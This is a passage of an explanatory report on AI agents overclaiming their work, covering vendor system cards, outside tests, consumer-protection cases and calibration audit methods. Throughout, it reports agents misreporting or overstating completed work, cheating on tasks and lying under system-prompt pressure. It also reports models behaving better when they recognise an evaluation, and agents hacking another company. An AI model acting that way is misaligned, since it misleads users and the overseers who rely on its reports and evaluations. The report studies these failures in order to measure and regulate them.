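The similar rates do not rule out a commercial pressure that all these companies share. Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, also sell access to their models and benefit when a model looks capable. The rates do count against explanations that apply only to proprietary models. They would also fit a cause unrelated to sales, such as similar training methods.

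The software around the models may also have made their results more alike. Smyth and colleagues ran all four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code, with its built-in instructions and tools. The three Claude models ran in the same software and misled readers in 73% of their incomplete reviews, almost the same rate as the open-weight models. Testing models from non-profit developers in several different programs would give better evidence about motive.

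### What vendors publish about their own agents

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly treat overclaiming as a fault. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Anthropic's figures show a large improvement on at least one measure, how often models summarise their coding work dishonestly. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to the June 2026 card as quoted in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

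In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs. Both results can be right, because the tasks differ and a vendor tends to improve what it measures. Greenblatt makes a similar point about the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which described models that behaved much better than the ones Greenblatt had used. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to its own tests, and that commercial incentives or other biases may also have led it to understate the problems.

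Anthropic publishes unflattering findings too. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes a part of the June card that covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic staff used Mythos 5, a restricted-access model. It documents six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often lies when a system prompt tells it to assert something false. The company that builds a product on a model usually writes the system prompt, so this weakness could make it easier for a vendor to sell an agent that overstates its work.

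OpenAI's latest published comparison is in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misbehaviour of every kind, so the total could have halved without Astra overclaiming any less.

Outsiders have also questioned how far OpenAI's results apply to real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the largest improvements came on tests modelled on a known incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, while more realistic tests showed comparable misbehaviour in both models. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that Astra's system card barely explains OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations.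 The card doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell how precise the result is.

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in Astra's card. Anthropic measures how often this happens, and the blogger cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a sign that the model was treating the situation as a test was linked to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

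A small outside experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. The blogger peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, November 2026). Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

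A model that cheats less doesn't necessarily report its work more honestly. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But some of Fable 5.2's reports gave numbers that differed from those in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. After a couple of days of testing, peralice's impression was that the two models lie and overclaim about equally often.

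Vendors seem to think honesty attracts buyers. Transformer reported that OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" roughly means that the model behaves as people intend. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an executive at the legal AI company Harvey praising the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". OpenAI would have little reason to print that if it thought customers preferred an agent that hides its doubts. But this kind of advertising rewards a reputation for honesty, which a vendor can earn by choosing favourable tests as well as by selling a more honest agent. Anthropic's unflattering disclosures are harder to explain as marketing, although it may publish them for regulators, researchers and its own staff as much as for customers.

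## When does overstated reliability break consumer law?

A vendor that advertises an accurate or honest agent makes a claim that regulators can check. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does much of this work under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Legislators wrote most of these laws long before AI agents existed. They clearly cover a false accuracy figure in an advertisement, but it is much less clear how they apply to an agent that just sounds too sure.

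### The legal tests

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company deceives consumers if it makes a representation, omits something or follows a practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. The FTC set out this test in a 1983 policy statement and doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. A "reasonable consumer" is an ordinary member of the seller's intended audience, so the FTC would judge an advertisement for a coding agent by how developers understand it. A claim is "material" if it is likely to affect which product people buy or how they use it. An agent's overconfident report could therefore be material long after the sale, because it affects whether the user checks the work.

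Advertisers also need substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A vendor that advertises its agent as 95% accurate based on a guess breaks this rule even if the guess turns out to be right. The FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. The standard for AI products is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will have to show how they trained and tested the model.

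Unfairness is a separate test that doesn't require a misleading statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

### Claims about accuracy

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than a coin toss. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives the likely reason, which is that the underlying model was trained only for academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing content.

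An accuracy figure can therefore be correct for one kind of work and still mislead people who do a different kind. A vendor that measures its agent on clearly written coding tasks can't assume the same success rate for customers whose requests are vague.

The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, retain that evidence and notify its customers by email. The order lasts 20 years but covers only products that detect AI-generated content. It didn't require a payment, although each later violation could cost up to $53,088. Because Workado settled, no court decided whether it had broken the law.

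Texas attorney general Ken Paxton brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the agreement wasn't a financial settlement. If Pieces advertises such a figure in future, it has to explain what the figure means and how it was calculated.

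An error rate that low takes a lot of evidence to support. If n is the number of summaries checked and none contains a severe error, Pieces could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000 only when:

**(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

This requires about 300,000 summaries, which would take a reviewer 5,000 hours at one minute each. The result would also depend on which errors the company counted as severe, so the settlement's requirement to explain the measure is useful even without a fine. But Paxton didn't publish an error rate of his own, so the case doesn't establish how often the software was wrong.

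### Claims about autonomy

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dealt with a company that overstated how much its product could do unsupervised. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, Tesla began advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in May 2021. It also said the system was designed to make trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. The DMV said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, that the cars couldn't operate autonomously then and still can't.

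In November 2025, an administrative law judge found that the name "Autopilot" violated state law. The California DMV adopted the decision in December, giving Tesla 60 days to act before a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could avoid the suspension by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars can operate without a person actively monitoring them. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

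Tesla objected that no customer had complained in the case. The DMV didn't need a complaint, because it could compare the advertising with what the cars could do. The DMV also argued that Tesla's statement elsewhere about driver supervision contradicted the product names and didn't stop them from being misleading. The decision rests on rules for licensed car makers and dealers, so it doesn't bind companies that sell AI agents. But it shows that a regulator can treat a product's name as a factual claim. A vendor that calls its agent "autonomous" and then advises customers to review all its work could face the same objection.

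The FTC has also acted against companies that claimed their AI could replace a person. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and agreed to pay $193,000. Air AI's product is closer to the agents that Fin and its competitors sell. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) describes the case against Air AI as a traditional deception case about claims that a conversational AI tool could replace human customer service representatives. Both cases concern what the sellers promised, so neither settles how often an agent must ask for help.

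### Designs that skip a confirmation

A company can break the law through a product's design without making a false statement. In 2022 the FTC accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of charging players for items they hadn't meant to buy. One press of a button could complete a purchase, even if the player was only trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. The FTC cited more than a million complaints and internal discussions in which staff worried that a confirmation step would add friction and make some players reconsider. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds.

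The FTC called these charges unfair, not deceptive. The case is relevant to escalation because an agent that buys something without asking also skips a confirmation, as Operator did in the example from Rabanser and colleagues. The comparison is weaker for other kinds of action, because Epic charged players for purchases they hadn't approved, whereas someone who delegates a coding task has agreed to let the agent make many decisions.

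The FTC's case against Amazon concerned people who joined its Prime subscription without meaning to and then struggled to cancel. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had collected customers' payment details before disclosing the subscription's terms. Days later, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC relied largely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions and other offers that treat a customer's silence as consent to a charge. The act wouldn't apply to an agent just because it overstated its reliability, but it could apply if the agent signed a consumer up for a subscription without clear consent.

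In both cases, the FTC used internal records to show that employees knew the design confused people. Similar records about an AI agent might show that the vendor decided against having it ask users an extra question because that would lower the resolution rate, even though tests had found that the question prevented errors.

### False statements by an agent

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

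Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

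The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Broadly, the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The FTC's test for deception, by contrast, requires neither carelessness nor an actual loss. The decision doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia. It also concerned a plainly false statement, and an answer that was correct but too confident would not have supported the claim.

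The company that used the chatbot to serve its customers paid, and the tribunal didn't decide whether a software supplier should bear any of the cost. To recover the money, an airline would normally have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which might already have collected its fee for the conversation.

### What the companies paid

| Company | What regulators or customers objected to | Payment |
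|---|---|---|
| Workado | Claimed accuracy | None |
| Pieces | Claimed hallucination rate | None |
| Tesla (DMV case) | Claimed autonomy | None |
| DoNotPay | Claimed ability to replace a lawyer | $193,000 |
| Epic Games | Charges without proper consent | $245 million |
| Amazon | Enrolment and cancellation of Prime | $2.5 billion |
| Air Canada | Chatbot's false statement about a refund | C$812 |

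The two large payments came from companies with millions of affected customers and charges that were easy to count. The legal basis also mattered, because the shoppers' confidence act allows penalties for a first violation, while Section 5 alone usually doesn't. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC couldn't recover money for consumers through its main power to seek court orders. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

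A vendor might therefore keep most of what it earns from an unsupported accuracy claim. If the claim brings in $5 million in extra profit and the FTC then orders the vendor to stop making it but doesn't require a payment, the vendor loses only its legal costs and any customers who leave because of the publicity. State penalties and private lawsuits can add to these losses. But for a first offence, the FTC's power to punish exaggeration deters vendors less, beyond the existing risk to their reputation, than the amounts Epic and Amazon paid might suggest.

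### Whether a confident tone is a claim

An agent might say "this fixes the bug" about work that succeeds only 60% of the time, even if its vendor publishes no false figures. Deception law covers implied claims as well as express ones, and regulators look at the overall impression. The experiments described earlier suggest that an answer's wording strongly affects how much people rely on it. A regulator could argue that the agent's usual wording implies that it is more reliable than it is, and that the vendor is responsible because it sells the agent.

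The opposing argument is that almost any plain sentence would then count as a claim of high reliability. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), published by the policy group TechFreedom, explains that when an implied meaning isn't reasonably clear from the words themselves, the FTC's own rules require outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understand them that way. Sayyed also points out that vague boasts such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are usually puffery, which reasonable people don't take literally, and that the law generally leaves honestly stated opinions alone.

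A survey could provide the missing evidence. Researchers could show typical users an agent's original report and ask them to estimate the chance that the work is correct. If they said 90% on average and the true rate was 60%, the FTC would have evidence of what the wording conveyed and how far it was from the truth. To test whether the wording caused the mistake, researchers could show a second group a version that listed the skipped checks. If that group was more likely to check the work, the result would also bear on materiality.

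Sayyed accepts that claims about central characteristics such as performance are presumed material, so a regulator that proved a company made an implied reliability claim would have a good argument that the claim was material. But Sayyed thinks the FTC should be slower to act when a product is cheap, bought often and easy to evaluate, because competition already discourages deception. Many AI subscriptions are cheap and easy to compare on simple tasks. The case for holding back is weaker for an agent whose errors customers can't see, and Sayyed acknowledges that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others.

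Sayyed would limit liability to things one can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. Even this narrow standard would cover many cases of overclaiming. The agent that reported on 80 files after opening 11 made a statement that its log disproves. Numerical estimates are harder to test, because only results from many tasks can show that an agent's numbers are too high. The hardest case to win would be one based only on a confident tone, without a number or a factual claim.

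A general notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't necessarily protect a vendor, because fine print doesn't correct a prominent false impression. If an agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them, the user can't tell from a general notice that the report is false. Marking a specific answer as unchecked by the agent would be more useful, and much better for the vendor's defence.

### Silence and missing questions

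The FTC distinguishes between a half-truth and complete silence. A half-truth misleads by leaving out something the listener needs to understand what the speaker did say. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, for example, Grok 4.6 often delivered a review without mentioning the unread files. Because the reader had asked for a review of all the files, this omission could easily imply that Grok had read them all. A vendor's headline resolution rate raises the same issue if buyers don't know that it includes customers who stopped replying.

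Complete silence is harder to treat as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), the company knew that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors but hadn't adequately warned the farmers who used them. The FTC found that this silence wasn't deceptive, because it didn't amount to a false statement about the tractors, but that it was unfair. A vendor that says nothing about its agent's calibration would likewise have a reasonable defence against a charge of deception, but would still have to answer a charge of unfairness if the silence caused serious harm.

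The same test could apply to an agent that seldom escalates. In the earlier example, an agent with a 60% chance of success continued without a human check because it estimated its chance at 80%. This cost the buyer an average of $3 per task, even after counting the $5 saved by skipping the check. If 10,000 small businesses each gave the agent 1,000 such tasks, they would lose $30 million in total. The FTC can count many small losses together, so the injury could be substantial.

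The vendor's best defence would be that buyers could have avoided the loss. Fin's customers can add escalation rules, and Claude Code users choose whether to turn on automatic approval. But a company needs to know how often its agent fails to choose such settings sensibly, and it can't know that if the vendor holds the only good data on failures and doesn't share it. People who contact a customer-service agent have even less control, since they usually choose neither the vendor nor the settings.

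The FTC would also have to weigh the benefits, including fewer unnecessary interruptions for users. A low escalation rate alone wouldn't be enough to win a case, but a case would be easier to win if the vendor had rejected a small change that would have prevented many errors and added few questions.

### Intent and profit

Sayyed describes it as well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it deceived consumers. A vendor can't defend a false accuracy figure by showing that it believed the figure or that training made the agent overconfident by accident. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that profit caused the overstatement. A deception case mainly needs evidence that agents or their vendors overstate reliability and that the overstatement matters to consumers.

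Intent can still affect the case. If a vendor meant its wording to suggest that the agent had checked its work, the FTC can presume the suggestion was material. Knowledge of wrongdoing also makes it easier to recover money. An email from a manager asking for fewer expressions of doubt to raise sales would therefore help the FTC, even though the law doesn't require such evidence.

### Business buyers

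The FTC uses consumer law to protect small businesses as well as private individuals. International Harvester's customers were farmers, and Workado's users submitted marketing content. Air AI sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses. In Texas, Paxton acted over claims made to hospitals. A vendor therefore can't assume that selling to companies keeps it safe from these laws.

Large companies have a harder time claiming they were misled as consumers, because they can run a pilot, ask for test results and negotiate the contract, and a regulator would judge an advertisement by how such buyers understand it. They can also sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, though the contract may limit what they can recover or include a statement that they didn't rely on earlier promises. A competitor that loses sales because of a false advertisement can sue under the Lanham Act, a separate federal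 law. A vendor with an honest accuracy figure can therefore sue a competitor with an inflated one, but only if it can get enough evidence about the competitor's product.

### The FTC's position in late 2026

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, prefers to use existing laws. He told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He went further at a Reuters event in September, where he compared an agent to a tool and rejected language that makes agents sound like people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

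Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed records of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. Such records would help a vendor show that it had acted responsibly, but they would also show when an agent's final report was false. The remarks suggest that the current chair would have little sympathy for a vendor that blamed a false report on its agent, though they were made at an event after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and aren't a ruling on overconfidence.

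By then the FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported on 30 September in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. METR tests AI models and, unlike the other two, does not sell them. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

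In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported that the FTC sent the demands on 14 October and that each ran to more than 50 pages. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi's source said the FTC would send demands to other AI organisations later and planned to make senior executives testify. With the marketing materials, the FTC could compare what the companies promised with what they knew. But the investigation seems to focus on safety incidents, and a demand for documents isn't an accusation. No public report says the FTC is looking at calibration or false completion reports.

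On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case could help clarify when a general assurance about an AI product becomes a claim the company has to support.

In December 2025 the FTC also set aside the order from its 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, who led the agency by then, had dissented from the settlement as a commissioner. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that a company shouldn't be penalised because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool.

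A vendor of an overconfident agent could rely only partly on the Rytr decision, because Rytr's critics worried about what its customers might do to others, whereas an overconfident agent misleads its own customer. But the decision suggests that the current FTC would want evidence of actual losses before it called an agent's escalation settings unfair, so laboratory results on overconfidence might not be enough.

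### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is its most direct attempt to say what users may expect from an AI system. The agency published the proposal in July, after President Trump ordered it to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to AI outputs. In the announcement, the FTC (2026) said companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments.

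According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC starts its argument with advertising, quoting Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that consumers expect these systems to aim for the best answer they can give. A company that trains a system to pursue another goal would then deceive them unless it disclosed that goal prominently and persistently. The FTC adds that more than 90% of users don't check AI outputs further, a figure it takes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research.

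The FTC's examples are political, but its reasoning could also cover commercial goals. Suppose a vendor found that users preferred an agent that expressed no doubt, and trained its agent to hide low confidence to keep subscribers. The agent would then serve the vendor's interest in sales at the expense of users, who need to know when to check its work. If undisclosed steering toward a political goal is deceptive, undisclosed steering toward a commercial one seems deceptive too. Sayyed argues for a neutral rule, under which a hidden objective of either kind is unlawful only if consumers demonstrably expected something else and the difference was material.

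Accidental overconfidence would probably fall outside the proposal. The FTC says that hallucinations caused by technological limits don't themselves violate Section 5, although a company may violate it by misrepresenting how often they occur. It is unclear under the proposal whether overconfidence counts as a technical limit or a design choice when a vendor didn't choose it but measured it, knew how to reduce it and released the agent anyway.

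Critics object to the proposal on several grounds:

- Sayyed says the FTC infers one promise for a whole industry from scattered slogans. The figure on fact-checking may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train it.
- Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argues that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about what its system says. It contrasts this with the DoNotPay and Workado cases, which concerned specific claims about a product.
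- R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws, but warns against using Section 5 to police what algorithms say.
- The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.
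- Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government shouldn't decide what is true.

Most of these objections are weaker against a rule about an agent's reports on its own work. Whether an agent ran a test is a question of fact, which a regulator can answer without taking a position on history or politics. The free-speech argument is weaker too, because a false statement about a service a company sells looks more like ordinary commercial deception than editorial judgement. Courts haven't thoroughly tested that distinction.

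Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July 2026. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law, so it wouldn't create new duties or bind a court. But the proposal shows vendors that the agency considers hidden design goals a possible form of deception.

### European and British law

The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. These decisions include whether to keep a product as well as whether to buy it, so the ban could cover an agent's false reports if they persuade someone to continue a subscription. Authorities can also require a trader to provide evidence for its factual claims.

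In the EU, as in the United States, good faith isn't a defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency told customers that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract, but then broke the guarantee. The Court of Justice held that a misleading statement of this kind is unfair even if the trader took proper care. On that reasoning, a vendor that honestly trusted a faulty test could still be liable for advertising the result.

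The directive protects consumers but not companies. A separate directive from 2006 covers misleading advertising to businesses, but it does not cover everything a product outputs during use. A firm misled by its agent's final reports would usually have to rely on its contract or on national law.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's credit. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so they can't withhold an error rate just because publishing it would help competitors. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it, and specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

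These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Most coding and customer-service agents won't be in either group. The act also doesn't require an agent to match its confidence to its chance of success on each task.

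The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and other problems consumers face online. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to affect vendors soon. It could eventually cover an interface that steers people away from human help, depending on the final wording.

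Britain can punish a first offence more heavily than the FTC can. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law covers misleading statements and omissions, much as EU law does. The CMA says in guidance published in 2026 that businesses are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

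That gives a business a strong reason to check an agent before letting it deal with customers, but it puts less direct pressure on the vendor. If an agent confidently gives a British shopper the wrong refund terms, the CMA can pursue the shop, which then has to recover its loss from the vendor. Under the public pricing terms described earlier, the shop may get back no more than the fee.

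## How can an audit detect a bias towards confidence?

A shop that is responsible for its agent's mistakes needs to know how often the agent is wrong and whether its misjudgements are biased towards confidence. An auditor can usually find out both by comparing what the agent stated, did and reported with what happened. It is much harder to show that a commercial incentive caused the bias.

### Why the usual measure hides the direction

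The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares average confidence with the success rate in each group. If group m contains n_m of the N tasks, then:

**ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |average confidence in m − success rate in m|**

A calibration measure that uses absolute values treats confidence that is ten points too high the same as confidence that is ten points too low. The signed calibration gap (average confidence minus the success rate) keeps the direction of the error, so a positive gap indicates overconfidence.

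The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better:

**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − y)²**

Two imaginary agents show how the measures differ. Agent A states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them. Agent B states 90% confidence on half of its tasks and succeeds on 80% of those. It states 60% confidence on the other half and succeeds on 70% of those.

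| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed gap | +0.10 | 0 |
| Overconfident part of the ECE | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident part of the ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.195 |

An auditor who looked only at the ECE would rate the two agents as equally flawed, although only A is biased towards confidence. The signed gap shows this difference, but it is zero for B even though B is off by ten points on every task, because the errors cancel out. Large errors in both directions also nearly cancelled out for GPT-5-mini in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids both problems by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part that add up to the total, as in the table.

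*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the ECE and the signed gap for 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of +9 points.

### How an agent can score well by being vague

An agent can be well calibrated and still useless for deciding which work to check. Suppose 50 tasks each have a 90% chance of success and another 50 each have a 50% chance. An honest agent states those figures, while a vague one states 70% every time. Both have an expected signed gap of zero between stated confidence and success rate, but only the honest agent's figures identify the tasks that are more likely to fail.

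The vague agent would get a slightly better ECE on average, because success rates vary more by chance in two groups of 50 than in one group of 100. Its ECE would average about 0.033, compared with about 0.045 for the honest agent. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a related trick, in which a forecaster lowers its ECE by basing its predictions on past results. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found that every earlier calibration measure they knew of could reward misreporting.

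The honest agent has the better Brier score, by 0.17 to 0.21. But the score also depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that claims certainty on tasks it gets right 90% of the time scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.25 a perfectly calibrated agent scores on tasks with a 50% chance of success. Auditors should compare agents' Brier scores only on the same tasks.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure called averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It picks a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and separates the tasks rated below it from the rest. In each group it adds up the differences between confidence and result, then squares the total:

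**ATB = average over all cut-offs of [(Σ below (q − y))² + (Σ above (q − y))²] / N²**

Chance adds the same amount to the expected score whatever confidence the agent states, so the agent can't improve that score by misreporting. But an agent that always states its exact average success rate can get the same score as an honest one on a fixed set of tasks, so the auditor also needs to know how often the agent gives higher confidence to a success than to a failure. *CALIBER* (2026) reports this figure alongside the ECE and the Brier score for the same reason.

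The proof also assumes that the agent makes all its estimates before it sees any results. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) deals with the harder case in which results arrive one at a time. An auditor can avoid this case by collecting every estimate before revealing any results.

### How many tasks an audit needs

Suppose an agent attempts 400 tasks, states 85% confidence on each and succeeds on 280 of them (70%). The gap is 15 points. The standard error shows how far the success rate would typically vary by chance if the auditor repeated the test with similar tasks:

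**standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points**

The gap is more than six times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor can use a one-sided test because the question is whether the agent is overconfident, not merely miscalibrated. The lower limit is 15 − 1.645 × 2.3, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true gap is at least 11 points.

With only 25 tasks, the standard error would be 9.2 points and the lower limit would fall just below zero, so the same gap could be due to chance. Detecting small biases takes large samples, and an auditor needs about 1,400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three points at this success rate.

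These figures assume that the results are independent. If the auditor ran 100 tasks four times each, and the agent got the same result every time it repeated a task, the 400 results would contain only as much information as 100, and the standard error would double to 4.6 points.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and state their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. They calculated the true chance from official life tables. On the hardest questions, models stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. On easier ones, they tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any motive, because confidence responds only partly to difficulty.

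A vendor could make its agent seem less overconfident by changing the mix of tasks. If the agent is 20 points overconfident on hard tasks and five points underconfident on easy ones, an even mix gives an average overconfidence of 7.5 points. With 80% easy tasks the average is zero, although the agent hasn't changed. To prevent this, the auditor should report each kind of task separately and give each kind the same weight in every audit.

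### Agents that state no number

If an agent states no probability, the auditor can look at when it asks for help. With the costs used earlier, $5 for a human check and $20 for an uncaught error, the agent should escalate to a person when its chance of being right is below 75%. An escalation is missed if the agent acts on a case below that threshold, and needless if it escalates a case above it. The auditor cannot observe this chance for a single case, but can estimate it from the agent's success rate on similar cases.

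The auditor should compare the total cost of missed escalations with that of needless ones, not only count them. Suppose an error costs the buyer $20 and a check costs $5. The agent misses 60 escalations on tasks it gets right 70% of the time. Each costs the buyer an extra $1 on average, because the expected cost of an error is $6 and a check costs $5. The agent also makes 20 needless escalations on tasks it gets right 95% of the time, and each wastes $4 on average. There are three times as many missed escalations, but the needless ones cost more in total ($80 compared with $60). If the agent's success rate on the first group of tasks were 60%, each missed escalation would cost $3, for a total of $180.

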